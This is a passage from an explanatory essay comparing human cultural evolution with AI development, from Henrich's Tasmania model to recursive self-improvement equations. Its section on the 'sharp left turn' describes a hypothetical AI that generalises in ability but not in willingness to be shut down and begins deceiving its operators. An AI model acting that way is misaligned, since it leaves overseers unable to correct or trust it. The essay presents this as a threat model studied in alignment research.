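The difference matters because a discovery can be sudden. If culture took off when our ancestors happened to discover a particular trick, the takeoff is a precedent for abrupt change. In Pope's account, it was a one-time escape from an unusually wasteful process. Kulveit concludes that nobody understands the event well enough to draw either lesson.

*The Cultural Brain Hypothesis* (2018) offers one answer to his puzzle about the unclaimed gain, using a computer simulation in which both brain size and reliance on copying can evolve. When the simulated animals already relied on copying each other, large brains and social learning evolved under a wide range of conditions, provided that copying was more than 85% accurate. When they started out learning alone, which is more plausible, the threshold rose to nearly 100%. If no animal knows much, there is little worth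 copying, so individuals that invest in copying lose out before their descendants can benefit. The researchers admit that they deliberately made it hard for social learning to evolve, so the exact thresholds mean little. But the result shows how a large gain could go unclaimed for a very long time, even though many animals copy each other to some extent.

### More accurate copying

In the arithmetic above, knowledge can keep growing only if copying keeps getting more accurate or if each generation makes more discoveries than the last. Humans seem to have done both.

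Social learning is common among animals. *Conditions under which faithful cultural transmission through teaching promotes cumulative cultural evolution* lists examples from chimpanzees, chaffinches, killer whales and a reef fish. Chimpanzees maintain simple traditions this way, and some animals invent new behaviour. However, the accurate transmission of complex skills seems rare outside our own species. Researchers call the human pattern a *ratchet* because people keep each improvement while they work on the next one.

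Experimenters study the ratchet with transmission chains, in which each participant learns from what the previous one produced. Participants have made paper aeroplanes, hand-axes and baskets this way. According to *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs* (2024), a review of such experiments, products are more likely to improve along the chain when people can teach or talk to each other. Participants do not have to understand why an improvement works, as long as they copy the solutions that succeed. In one task, people made a wheel roll faster over several generations without learning anything about the physics.

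In *Young children copy cumulative technological design in the absence of action information*, children reproduced a design without having watched anyone build it. This suggests that finished objects alone can pass on some knowledge, which would make human culture harder to lose. A child who finds a well-made basket might work out how to make one, even if its weaver has died.

Some animals' behavior also improves as it passes from one animal to the next. In *Cultural evolution of systematically structured behaviour in a non-human primate*, baboons had to reproduce patterns, and each animal's attempts became the patterns for the next. The patterns gradually became more structured. Pairs of homing pigeons fly more direct routes when a newcomer replaces one experienced member in each of several rounds. *Cumulative route improvements spontaneously emerge in artificial navigators* (2024) reproduced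 the pigeons' result with very simple simulated birds that had no advanced communication or thought.

These cases support Kulveit's claim that accumulation does not require a special kind of mind, but they are still far from human culture. A pigeon's route can improve only until it is straight, whereas human techniques make further techniques possible, as pottery did for storing food and smelting metal.

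People have also improved how they learn from one another. *Paradox of diversity in the collective brain* separates genetic contributions to this learning, such as the ability to attend to the same thing as someone else, from later cultural ones, such as breaking a skill into simpler steps. In many hunter-gatherer societies, adults teach by letting children watch, perhaps slowing down their movements. Many herding peoples teach more explicitly, and compulsory schooling arrived in response to the Industrial Revolution. Schools are themselves a product of culture, and they made later generations better at absorbing knowledge without changing their brains at birth.

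### More people to learn from

The case that population size matters rests largely on Tasmania. People walked there from mainland Australia about 34,000 years ago, and rising seas cut them off between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived in the eighteenth century, they found perhaps 4,000 Tasmanians, who had the simplest technology of any people known at the time. *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (Henrich, 2004) describes their entire toolkit as having about 24 items. Aboriginal Australians 200 kilometres to the north had nearly all of these and hundreds more, including boomerangs, fishing nets and sewn bark canoes.

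Archaeological evidence suggests that the Tasmanians lost some of their technology. Their ancestors had made bone tools at least 18,000 years ago. At Rocky Cape, archaeologists found one bone tool for every three stone tools in layers 7,000 years old, but only one for every 15 in layers 4,000 years old. Bone tools disappeared about 3,500 years ago. Fish seem to have supplied about a fifth of the islanders' meat until 5,000 years ago, but by 3,800 years ago fish bones had vanished from sites all over the island. When Europeans later caught fish in huge numbers, the Tasmanians watched with surprise and refused to eat any.

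Henrich explained the losses with a model of imperfect copying. Everyone in a group of *N* learners tries to copy the most skilled person. Most do worse than this model, typically by an amount α. But people make different mistakes, with a spread β, and now and then a lucky one does better. The average skill in the group then changes in each generation by

Δz = −α + β(0.577 + ln *N*).

The −α term is the skill the group loses through bad copying. The other term is the skill it gains because the next generation can copy whoever did best, and the best attempt is likely to be better in a bigger group. Skill improves only if the gain exceeds the loss, which requires more than e^(α/β − 0.577) learners. That number rises steeply for skills that are hard to copy.

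| Typical loss divided by spread (α/β) | Learners needed to keep improving |
|---|---|
| 6 | about 230 |
| 7 | about 620 |
| 8 | about 1,700 |
| 9 | about 4,600 |

Henrich estimated that Tasmania had about 800 effective learners, after excluding children and older people and assuming that men and women learned different crafts. By the formula, 800 learners would keep improving a skill with a ratio of 7 but gradually lose one with a ratio of 8. This fits one feature of the record, which is that Tasmanian stone tools became slightly finer while bone tools declined and disappeared. A general decline in ability or effort would not explain that difference.

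Other researchers had proposed that the Tasmanians gave up fishing and fitted clothing because neither was worth the effort in their climate. Henrich compared them with the Ona and Yahgan of Tierra del Fuego, at the tip of South America, who lived in a colder place and hunted similar animals but had bows, barbed spears, nets and good canoes. The Ona and Yahgan were at least twice as numerous as the Tasmanians and had never lost contact with their neighbours to the north. Henrich also cited a comparison of food-getting tools among 23 foraging peoples, in which the Tasmanians tied for last with the Tiwi, another isolated island people off the Australian coast.

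Critics have disputed nearly every part of this account. One archaeologist suggested that the fish bones came from the stomachs of butchered seals, so the Tasmanians may never have fished. *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* (2019) cites a review that found no overall loss of complexity after isolation. The islanders stopped making simple bone tools, but they produced clothes, canoes and more complex stone tools. According to the same review, data from other hunter-gatherers do not support a link between population and technology.

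The mathematics also depends on its assumptions. *Cumulative Cultural Evolution and Demography* reports a suggestion that the result may hold only if skills follow a statistical distribution in which exceptional performances are fairly common, and if learners strongly prefer to copy the best. Querbes, Vaesen and Houkes (2014), in *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture*, found that population size matters much less under a definition of complexity taken from the economist Herbert Simon. *Population thinking and natural selection in dual-inheritance theory* notes that some small populations maintain very complex technology.

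Tests of whether larger groups develop better technology have had mixed results. *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (Collard, Ruttle and colleagues, 2013) compared 40 groups of farmers and herders and found that larger populations had more tools and more complex ones. The 2019 study was a laboratory experiment in which participants made paper aeroplanes after seeing planes from one, two or four people in the previous round. Among these participants, flight distances improved over the rounds only when they had one person to copy. People who worked alone improved about as much. Participants who saw more planes had better ones available but didn't benefit from them, perhaps because they could not keep so many designs in mind. Other experiments in the 2024 review found that larger or partly connected groups did better.

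The evidence does not establish that technology depends on population in the precise way Henrich proposed. However, a short laboratory task is a poor test of how a craft survives for centuries, and Henrich's model concerns people who can recognise the best performer and focus on copying that person.

Aboriginal Tasmanians and mainland Australians had the same ancestry but were separated for about ten thousand years, and ended up with about 24 kinds of tool in Tasmania and hundreds on the mainland. Nobody has found a difference in their brains that could account for this. Whether the Tasmanians lost nets and boomerangs or never had them, the gap must have come mainly from what people learned from each other.

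Population size may also help explain why progress sped up after farming began. Better tools can feed more people, and more people make more discoveries. In Henrich's formula, each doubling of the population adds a fixed amount, about 0.7β, to the rate of improvement, so population has to keep multiplying for progress to accelerate steadily. Population grew for most of the past ten thousand years, and that growth didn't require better brains.

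### How culture changed the genes

Better brains and accumulated knowledge are not entirely separate causes, because culture alters which genes are useful. Biologists call the result *gene-culture coevolution*.

Milk is the standard example. Most mammals stop producing lactase, the enzyme that digests milk sugar, after weaning. Once people began to keep animals for milk, adults who could digest it had another source of food, and gene variants that keep the enzyme working throughout life became common in several dairying populations. People have herded milk animals for less than ten thousand years, or about 400 generations. By the formula Yudkowsky used, a variant would need an advantage of more than 6% to spread throughout a population of 500,000 in that time, which is very strong selection. Most of the world's adults still digest milk sugar poorly. Yoghurt and many cheeses contain less milk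 sugar than milk does, and a herder could learn to make them in a season.

Cooking is older and may have had deeper effects. People have to learn how to keep a fire and cook over it, and cooked food is softer, easier to digest and provides more energy. Humans have small teeth and short guts for primates of their size, and many researchers regard these as adaptations to cooked or otherwise processed food. Some think the energy saved on digestion helped support a larger brain. The dates are uncertain because traces of fire rarely survive, but the changes would have taken at least hundreds of thousands of years.

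Yudkowsky cites 2007 research claiming that the rate of human genetic change rose a hundredfold after farming began. He suspects that much of this change affected skin colour and the digestion of milk and wheat rather than intelligence, but allows that some of the gains in human ability over the past ten thousand years may be genetic.

Culture could also have enlarged the brain. *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis* proposes that the benefits of a bigger brain outweigh its drawbacks when there is more worth learning, and that individuals with bigger brains then add to what others can learn. If this is right, some of the brain growth that Yudkowsky attributed to the rewards of thinking came from having more to learn. Learned knowledge would have shaped the brain's evolution, but nobody could use it to redesign a living brain, so the hardware still changed only at the pace of selection.

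## What in an AI system corresponds to genes, learning and culture

Researchers who apply this history to AI have to decide which part of an AI system corresponds to genes, which to a lifetime's learning and which to culture. They have chosen differently, which is partly why their forecasts differ.

### Three ways to match the parts

To build a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, engineers first write the training code and choose the network's architecture, meaning how its parts connect. During training, the network reads an enormous amount of text in batches. After each batch, a procedure called gradient descent slightly adjusts every weight in the direction that would have reduced the network's errors. The developer then freezes the weights and puts the model into use. The model can still use whatever is in its *context window*, the text it can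 read at one time.

One comparison treats training as evolution. Gradient descent and natural selection both build something complicated through a long series of small changes, and nobody has to understand the result. In this comparison, the trained weights correspond to the brain an animal is born with, the running model corresponds to the animal, and what the model learns during a task corresponds to lifetime learning.

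Another comparison treats training as a lifetime. Byrnes (2025), in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, matches the human genome to the code for training and running an AI. Training corresponds to growing up, and the trained system to an adult. Engineers take the place of evolution, for instance when they run an automatic search over architectures or training settings. The relative sizes support this comparison, because training code takes up far less space than the weights, much as a genome can store far less information than a brain's synapses.

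Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a report from Google DeepMind, describe three routes by which AI could help to improve AI, and pair each with a process in human history:

- The genetic route changes the instructions for building an AI, which include its code and the designs of its chips.
- The memetic (cultural) route uses anything an AI produces that saves effort later, such as a proof, a software tool or a page of notes.
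- The cooperative route divides work among specialists. This frees resources, which the group can use to grow and specialise further.

They treat cooperation as separate from culture because access to knowledge is not enough. Even with every relevant book, Einstein could not have worked out general relativity if he had needed to hunt or farm for his food. Today's groups of AI agents gain mostly from working in parallel rather than from specialization, since the "specialists" are often one general model with different instructions.

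The table follows one generation of a model through all three comparisons. Some entries are interpretations, because none of these writers covers every stage.

| Stage | Training as evolution | Training as a lifetime | Code as genes, outputs as culture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers write the training code | no close counterpart | evolution shapes the genome | genetic evolution |
| Training sets the weights | evolution shapes the inborn brain | a person grows up and learns | a newcomer absorbs existing culture |
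| The model works on a task | an animal learns during its life | an adult works but forms no lasting memories | new culture appears |
| The model saves notes for later | some learning outlives the animal | the adult keeps a notebook | culture accumulates |
| A successor trains on its outputs | a lifetime's learning enters the genes | the young learn from their elders | culture passes to a new generation |
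| Copies divide up a project | animals cooperate | people specialise | cooperative evolution |

If training corresponds to evolution, current models resemble animals without culture because they lose what they learn during each task. Their abilities might jump once running models can keep what they learn and build on it. But if training corresponds to a lifetime, it is already the fast kind of learning, and its results already reach later models through code and data, so such a jump should not be expected.

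Genewein and colleagues at Google DeepMind think that genetic improvement could matter much more for AI than it has for humans since *Homo sapiens* appeared, because engineers and AI systems can edit an AI's code at any time. Human genes changed slowly, so culture accounted for most human improvement in recent history.

In this scheme, the line between genes and culture also differs from the line between hardware and software. Training code is software and a chip design is a plan for hardware, but both count as genes. The human precedent then suggests that an AI's accumulated outputs could outpace changes to its code and chips, but it doesn't indicate whether better code could outpace better chips.

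### The sharp left turn

The best-known forecast based on comparing AI training to evolution comes from Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Soares guessed that some team will eventually build an AI that generalises far beyond its training and masters physics, bioengineering and psychology well enough to threaten the whole world more or less on its own. He thought it probably would not need specific training for its most impressive feats, just as humans reached the Moon without first evolving over many generations to be good at rocket engineering.

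Soares called this a "sharp left turn". For him, the important change is reaching the kind of general intelligence that humans have and chimpanzees lack. Recursive self-improvement is one way this could happen, but the term does not refer to it. Humans cannot redesign their own minds, yet they have far surpassed other animals, and their machines fly faster and higher than any bird and carry far more.

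The other half of the hypothesis is that alignment will not generalise along with ability. Natural selection favoured apes that passed on more of their genes. As a result, apes evolved hunger and sexual desire, which usually had that effect in the conditions they lived in, but they did not evolve the aim of spreading their genes. Their human descendants became able to understand that aim but did not adopt it. They invented condoms, and they would resist anyone who tried to take away their enjoyment of good food.

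Soares imagined a company that trains its AI to follow instructions in English, answer moral questions correctly and let its operators remove it from games. Every test goes well. Then the AI's abilities generalise, but its willingness to be shut down does not, because shutdown would interfere with whatever it is now pursuing. It may also start to deceive its operators.

He expected this difference because many kinds of training teach the same lessons about accurate belief and useful planning. An AI that misjudges how a bridge carries weight will make bad predictions whatever it wants the bridge for, so experience tends to correct the mistake. Experience does not correct a goal in the same way, because an AI whose goal differs from its makers' can predict the world just as well as one that shares their goal.

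Soares admitted that the hypothesis is inconvenient because he thought most of the evidence that could give advance warning was already available, so people unconvinced by it might stay unconvinced until too late. He said a better technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind. For now, his argument relies heavily on a single case, which applies to AI only if training resembles evolution in the relevant way.

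### Pope's case that the human jump has no counterpart

Pope denied that it does. He argued that human abilities leapt because people began to preserve learning that had always been lost at death. To recreate those conditions, he thought, an AI developer would have to do something absurdly wasteful: start a learner from nothing, let it take billions of steps, delete it, make one small adjustment to its design and start again. If a learner then found a way to pass some of its learning on to its successor, the gain would be enormous.

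Developers do not work like this. As Pope pointed out, the most effective known way to use a computing budget is to train one large model. Splitting the same budget among millions of tiny models with slightly different designs would achieve much less. Researchers have tried placing one learning process inside another. One such method used 10 to 40 times as much computation on the inner process as on the outer, but later researchers removed almost all of the inner learning and got about the same performance.

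Developers usually discard the old weights when they train a new model. Pope granted this but replied that each leading model uses several times as much computation as the last, so reusing the earlier work would not add much. If each model used ten times as much as the last, all the earlier models together would have used only about 11% as much as the newest. In his account of human evolution, the inner process took about a billion steps for each step of the outer one.

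Pope still thought a fast takeoff was possible, and described two routes to it. AI systems could contribute to AI research, and progress might accelerate sharply once they contributed more than people do. They could also seek out or refine their own training data. To improve at bioengineering, for instance, an AI might run and analyse biological experiments much faster than human scientists can.

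He expected neither route to be as abrupt as the arrival of human culture, because neither would suddenly make learning many orders of magnitude faster. Researchers can also study early forms of both routes. He considered eight alignment techniques and eleven recent advances in AI capabilities, and did not expect any of the advances to make any of the techniques fail catastrophically. He based this on judgment rather than experiment, and urged researchers to test the techniques against the advances. The data route worried him more, because models get their values mainly from their training data, and repeated training on data they generated themselves could shift those values away from human ones.

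Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, replied that Pope's standard was too strict. Developers could unintentionally create a powerful inner learner, which would only have to be better at the things that matter and would not need a billion times the resources of the outer process. Mowshowitz also thought that both of Pope's routes closely resemble culture. AI systems that improve AI training are like people who work out how to teach others, and AI systems that make their own training data are like parents and teachers who write material for children. If many copies of a human-level researcher worked at computer speed, he saw no reason why progress could not accelerate by orders of magnitude.

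He raised a more general objection about evidence. If civilisation had grown gradually over millions of years, and people consciously tried to have as many descendants as possible, anyone who believed in the sharp left turn would surely have become less confident. Since neither is true, they can reasonably be more confident.

This is sound as long as the cause of the human jump is uncertain, and Kulveit's objections suggest that it is. If Pope is right about the cause, the jump is evidence about AI only to the extent that AI development also wastes something on a huge scale, and Mowshowitz's comparison with culture does not show that it does. Mowshowitz's point about speed still holds, because the effect of many fast AI researchers does not depend on how culture began.

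### Learning without new material

In a comment under Pope's post, Steven Byrnes suggested that AI still lacked a step he called *autonomous learning*, the ability to keep improving without new material from outside. For example, mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper will come out knowing more mathematics.

AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that plays chess, shogi and Go, also learned autonomously. Its neural network suggested moves, and a search looked ahead from them to find better ones. Training then adjusted the network to suggest those better moves immediately, so the next search started with better suggestions. AlphaZero reached superhuman play in days. Byrnes wrote that nobody knew how to make language models improve like this without limit, and that if someone got it to work stably, a fast takeoff might follow.

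Another commenter replied that any sudden improvement in methods could cause a fast takeoff, and that this one seemed no more likely to be sudden than others. Developers had plenty of text and could train on it cheaply, so they had little reason to work on autonomous learning. Byrnes then asked the commenter to compare two ways to spend a week looking for a good new AI experiment. One is to read AI papers in random order, spending exactly one second on each word. The other is to follow promising leads, reread confusing passages and stop to think. People would obviously do far better if they could choose what to read and how long to spend on it.

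The commenter agreed about people but not about the AI systems of the time, which learned more efficiently by predicting text. The commenter did concede that takeoff would be extremely fast if an AI with a much better memory than a person's learned as efficiently as a person from all ten trillion *tokens* (words or parts of words) of its training text. Reading that much text at one second per token would take about 317,000 years. The two disagreed mainly about whether AI would reach that efficiency in one leap.

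Byrnes developed the idea in 2025 by dividing progress, in both science and evolution, into three necessary parts, which are a source of new variations, a way to select the good ones, and a way to build on what has been selected. He argued that Pope had explained how humans pass on ideas in great quantity but had neglected selection and accumulation. An AI that generates ideas without judging them produces more and more nonsense unless people sort through its output.

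Judgment is easy where something outside the AI can check its answers. A chess program can detect checkmate, and the proof checker Lean can confirm every step of a formal proof. Moral philosophy, business and military strategy have no such checker. Human mathematicians also developed their subject without one. They relied on a sense of which ideas are plausible and fit together, and that sense improved with practice. Byrnes wrote that public AI models did not yet combine generation, selection and accumulation to any significant degree, though he warned that his information might already be out of date.

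Mathematics has since advanced quickly. Genewein and colleagues mention an AI-built proof that solutions of the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can blow up in finite time. They also mention hundreds of mathematical manuscripts that AI generated in a single batch, many of them formalised in Lean. Such results show that AI can generate and select new ideas in a field with reliable checks. In fields without such checks, they see evaluation as one of the most plausible practical barriers to self-improvement, which they think could stall if feedback cannot keep up.

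Byrnes agreed with Pope that evolution is a poor model of AI training, but he reached a gloomier conclusion. In his story, a demigod named Ev designs humans 100,000 years ago so that each will leave as many descendants as possible. Ev gives them a powerful ability to learn and adds sensible drives, such as a taste for sugar and an aversion to pain. She tests the design in prehistoric Africa, where it works, and then leaves. When she returns, humans are eating ice cream, playing video games and using birth control.

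In this story, Ev corresponds to AI programmers, human learning to AI training, and the long absence to a period in which AI systems work out new things without detailed supervision. The analogy doesn't require training to resemble evolution. Ev's mistake was to rely on drives she had tested only in a world her creations would soon transform.

Programmers don't have to leave for 100,000 years, and they have tests and monitoring that Ev lacked. There is also an argument that alignment should generalise more easily than ability. People can object to a new plague without knowing how to make one, so an AI that learned their preferences could apply them to inventions nobody has thought of yet. This works if the AI keeps those preferences as its ideas change. Byrnes was mostly pessimistic about that, although he expected the transition to be more gradual than a single training run.

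### What recent models keep from their work

Deployed models lose most of what they learn during use. Developers have good reasons to freeze the weights, according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*. If every user's feedback changed the model, malicious users could teach it to be racist, and even well-meaning users would probably make it forget its original training. Researchers have known since 1989 that new training can overwrite what a neural network learned earlier.

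Many AI agents keep notes outside their weights. An agent about to fill its context window may write a summary and continue from it. *Prosaic Continual Learning* points out that these summaries serve the same purpose as saved memories, because in both the model compresses information for a future instance of itself.

Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026), in *Learning on the Job*, measured how much notes can help agents, using the memory system of their employer, The Memory Company. The agents handled 97 simulated banking requests four times each and could search about 700 policy documents. After each attempt, an agent could write down a rule for next time. Agents that learned only whether they had succeeded reached 1.6 times the success rate of agents without memory. Those that also saw the correct actions after a failure reached 2.6 times the rate of agents without memory, and solved 22 of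 the 84 requests that the latter never solved.

Those figures are for Mistral Large, an open-weight model. Claude Sonnet 5, a stronger model, rose from about 25% to 40% with corrections. But the same requests came up four times, so an agent could benefit just from remembering an answer. The experiment is therefore better evidence that notes preserve knowledge than that agents build on it.

Each model also did better when it read the other's notes, with success rates rising by about 22 percentage points for Mistral and 7 for Claude. The notes were in ordinary language, so a model with different weights could use them, much as two people can learn from the same book. This resembles culture in all three comparisons. The transfer can fail. Tablan and colleagues cite work in which one model's memory made another perform worse because it recorded the first model's habits along with its knowledge.

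Agents showed more modest abilities on a harder test. For *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), more than 50 professionals wrote 120 tasks, each with five levels that draw on knowledge from earlier ones. An agent had to pass each level to reach the next. Its weights stayed frozen, but it kept its notes and skills from task to task. The best system, Claude Opus 5 running in Claude Code, passed 47.67% of the levels and completed all five in 23.3% of the tasks. These scores do not measure learning alone, because an agent can fail a level that is too hard for it even with useful notes.

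The same benchmark's designers distinguish keeping more knowledge from getting better at acquiring it, and count only the latter as recursive self-improvement. An agent that records a customer's preferences has learned something, but one that finds a better way to decide what to record may learn more from every later task. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) proposes a system in which an inner loop updates the stored knowledge and an outer loop uses the agent's results to improve how it manages memory.

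Some researchers want to move the lessons into the weights. Ye, Dong and colleagues, in *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026), extract general lessons from records of a model's use and then train the model on them. This fits best with comparing training to learning over a lifetime, because an adult who learns at work changes the same brain that learned at school. If training corresponded to evolution, experience would be changing the genes directly, which natural selection cannot do. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* argues that learning by updating the weights may be closer than many people assume, and warns that some alignment research depends on frozen weights.

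Models can also pass on knowledge by producing training data for their successors. Genewein and colleagues cite AlphaZero, which became a better player by training on its own games while its code stayed the same. They think language models plausibly already benefit in this way, because the reasoning the models write out can become training data for the next generation. They class this as culture. If training is treated as a model's lifetime, this transfer also corresponds to the young learning from their elders.

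Pope was right that AI development keeps most of what matters from training, as data, methods and finished models, but Tablan and colleagues are also right that deployed agents discard nearly everything they learn while working. Nobody has shown that this discarded experience is comparable in value to what humans gained from culture. Much of it repeats what the model already learned in training, and developers can recover some of it by training on records of past work.

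### Whether a brain has software

In *The hardware is the software*, the engineering physicists Laydevant, Wright and colleagues (2023) reject the assumption, made so far in this comparison, that a brain has hardware and software like a computer. They argue that how a brain thinks follows from the physical processes that carry out its thoughts. In the human cortex, for example, communication uses about 35 times as much energy as computation. They imagine aliens who evolved the ability to send and receive laser light. Long-distance signals in their brains would take little energy, and they could share thoughts directly, so they might never have needed language or writing as we know them.

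Hardware also influences which AI methods succeed. Neural networks advanced rapidly after 2012 partly because graphics chips, originally made for drawing images, are very good at the large matrix multiplications these networks need. A different kind of chip might have favoured a different kind of AI. Engineers can still replace the programs without replacing the chips, or the chips without the programs, but the programs' performance depends on how well the two fit together.

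Learning physically alters a brain, so people did not acquire mathematics on unchanged hardware, but the inherited plan for building a brain stayed nearly the same. Human history therefore still shows that one design for a learner can support a vast increase in ability when there is more to learn. In an AI system, however, the corresponding design includes the architecture and training code as well as the chips. Human history offers little evidence about how much an AI system could gain from better training methods on a fixed set of chips, because human culture has never been able to rewrite the brain's own learning methods.

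### What exact copying changes

Geoffrey Hinton, who simulated the Baldwin effect with Steven Nowlan, has described how an AI could be as inseparable from its hardware as a person is. In the abstract for a May 2023 lecture (CSER, *Geoff Hinton Public Lecture*, 2023), he considers low-power analog computers, which represent numbers by physical quantities such as voltages. Each machine would learn to exploit the quirks of its own circuits. Hinton calls this *mortal* computation because the knowledge would be useless on any other machine and would die with the one that learned it.

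*Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century* (Ulmann, Bournez et al., 2026) explains that analog computers that must tolerate small errors can compute the same functions as digital ones. The choice between them affects energy use, speed and how easily knowledge can move. *Mortal Computation* (2023) argues that human-level general AI may require software inseparable from its hardware. If so, such an AI would give up the main advantage Hinton sees in digital machines.

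A younger mortal computer could learn from an older one by imitating its answers. In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, Hinton (2023) calls this "a slow and painful process". Identical copies of a digital model can share what they learn faster. A thousand copies can each read a different part of a library and work out how their weights should change. The system then averages those changes and applies the result to every copy, so the copies stay identical and each benefits from the whole library. Two people cannot do this, because a connection in one brain has no exact counterpart in the other. Hinton thinks this sharing is why chatbots can learn thousands of times more than any one person.

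Exact copying also removes the losses that limit human culture. In the earlier arithmetic, a society that discovers 100 useful things per generation and passes on 90% of its knowledge can never hold more than 1,000. With perfect copying, it would have 1,000 after ten generations and 10,000 after a hundred, and the total could keep growing. In Henrich's formula, the loss α falls to zero, so even a very small group can keep improving its skills.

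But the gain in that formula comes from differences between learners, and identical copies tend to make the same mistakes. Developers can give copies different instructions or add some randomness to their answers, though Genewein and colleagues regard it as an open question how far such a group can match the benefits of real diversity. Copying also preserves faults, so every copy has the same weaknesses. But developers can repair one copy and replace the rest, or restore an earlier version.

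Exact copying is also of limited use between generations of models, because an old model's weights usually do not fit a new architecture. Code and data pass to the successor without loss, but the successor has to learn the old model's skills from examples, much as Hinton's younger analog computer would.

Developers can move a trained model to a faster chip without retraining it, as long as the architecture stays the same, whereas a person can't move into a better brain. An AI's programs and chips can therefore improve separately, and each new chip speeds up the model's use of what it has already learned.

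## What happens when designers run on the chips they design

Yudkowsky pointed out in 2013 that people had achieved all their growth since the invention of farming without being able to use any of the gains to get larger brains, faster nerve cells or better low-level mental processes. An AI could use its gains to improve the equivalents of all three, so he expected its abilities to grow much faster than human abilities ever have.

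In this argument, human history is a minimum for what AI could achieve. People got from stone tools to spacecraft with brains they could not upgrade, so a similar learner that can upgrade its hardware should do at least as well. How much better it does depends on how soon each upgrade arrives and how much it helps produce the next one.

### One investment or many

In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, a December 2008 blog post, Yudkowsky had already explained what he meant by reinvestment. A man who earns $100,000 a year buys a $10,000 bond that pays $500 a year, and spends the $500. His income rises once, to $100,500, and stays there. If he instead holds $100,000 in bonds that pay 5% and puts 80% of the interest into more bonds, his holding grows by 4% a year, compounded.

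Yudkowsky suggested testing whether a loop is strong by imagining that $10,000 falls from the sky. If the man spends it, his later income doesn't change. If he always invests half of any money he finds, his later income rises. Some programs resemble the man with one bond. A compiler, which translates programs into a form the machine can run, can make itself faster by processing its own code, but only once.

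The post was part of a long argument with the economist Robin Hanson about whether an AI could improve itself very quickly. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects their posts and many of their comments. "Foom" is Yudkowsky's word for a sudden, enormous rise in an AI's abilities.

### Solomonoff's equations

Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, described a feedback loop through computer hardware. He assumed that the cost of computing halves every four years when only human computer scientists work on it, and reasoned that it would halve every two years if an equal number of artificial ones joined them. The same money would then buy more artificial scientists, who would make computing cheaper still.

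He wrote this as two equations:

dc/dt = Rx and d(ln x)/dt = Ac.

Here *c* is the size of the whole community of computer scientists, with the human community counted as 1, and *x* is the computing power that a dollar buys. *R* is the rate of spending on artificial scientists, and *A* is a constant that gives the four-year halving when *c* is 1. The left-hand equation shows the community growing faster as computing gets cheaper, and the right-hand one shows the price of computing falling faster as the community grows.

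Together they make *c* infinite at a finite date, however small the spending. If each year's budget could buy, at the starting price, as much computing capacity as the whole human community has, that date is about four and a half years away. With a tenth of that budget it is about 11 years away, and with a hundredth about 21 and a half. Cutting the budget a hundredfold makes the wait less than five times as long, because most of the growth comes from the falling price.

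Solomonoff guessed that hardware equal to one human brain cost $10 million in 1985. Ten thousand such machines, roughly one for each scientist in the field, would have cost $100 billion then but only $100 million forty years later. In his model, spending $10 million a year from that point would take AI capability to infinity in about 11 years.

He did not take the infinity literally. He wrote that an infinity in science usually shows that the equations have stopped being valid. He thought the doubtful assumption was that the cost of computing would keep falling. Each earlier drop had needed a radically new technology, from vacuum tubes to transistors to integrated circuits. He admitted that for technologies nobody had discovered yet, "we only have a faith based on performance of the past". He still thought the artificial community could grow at least a hundredfold in those 11 years.

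Solomonoff assumed in his equations that doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress. Yudkowsky doubted this, because many discoveries depend on earlier ones. In his example, ten thousand researchers cannot do in one year what a hundred can do in a hundred years. He therefore considered what would happen if the number of researchers stayed the same but they thought faster.

### Using computers and running on them

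Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Yudkowsky used the name loosely for all growth in computing power, with a doubling time of 18 months. One of his readers, Tim Tyler, argued that this growth is already self-reinforcing, because chip engineers use computers.

Yudkowsky applied his test to engineers at Intel, the chip maker. He guessed that the next doubling would take about 19 months if they had to work with computers from 1998, and about 17 months if they received sealed computers from 2018 that they could use but not take apart. Computers help the engineers, but he thought chip progress depended mainly on other things.

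Jed Harris, who had worked in manufacturing process development at Intel for two years, disagreed in a comment. Engineers find the slowest paths through a chip by simulating its physics, and better simulations let them leave smaller safety margins. He estimated that with computers from ten years in the future, engineers could complete a design cycle hundreds of times faster. Yudkowsky replied that he had not known chip design relied so heavily on simulation.

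Harris did not conclude that chips themselves would improve hundreds of times faster. The manufacturing process limits how many transistors fit on a chip, and improving that process takes physical experiments, many of which would take just as long with faster computers. He expected Intel to use the extra computing power to try more radical designs. His estimate suggests that Yudkowsky's guess was much too low for design, but that faster computers would speed up work on manufacturing far less.

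Yudkowsky then imagined that the engineers were *uploads*, meaning software copies of human minds, and that they ran on the chips they produced. Every improvement in the chips would now speed up the engineers' thinking. The model has three steps:

1. For human engineers, computer speed grows exponentially with calendar time *t*. In suitable units, *s* = e^t.
2. Progress presumably depends on how long engineers have worked rather than on how often the Earth has gone round the Sun. If *y* is the time they have experienced, then *s* = e^y. Past data fit both formulas equally well, because human brains have always run at the same speed.
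3. Engineers who run on chips of speed *s* experience *s* years in each calendar year, so dy/dt = *s* = e^y.

The solution is y = −ln(C − t), where *C* is a date fixed by the starting point. As *t* approaches *C*, the engineers' experienced time and the speed of their chips both go to infinity.

With an 18-month doubling time, the engineers take 18 months to design chips that are twice as fast, and then start running on them. Their next 18 months of work take only nine calendar months, and the 18 after that take four and a half. The total, 18 + 9 + 4.5 and so on, approaches 36 months but never reaches it. In the continuous version, the engineers benefit from each small improvement at once instead of waiting for a full doubling. Their first doubling takes 13 months, and their speed becomes infinite after 18/ln 2, or about 26, months.

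This loop passes Yudkowsky's test easily. If someone gave the engineers chips from six doublings ahead, they would make progress 64 times as fast, and might notice only that the planets seemed to move more slowly.

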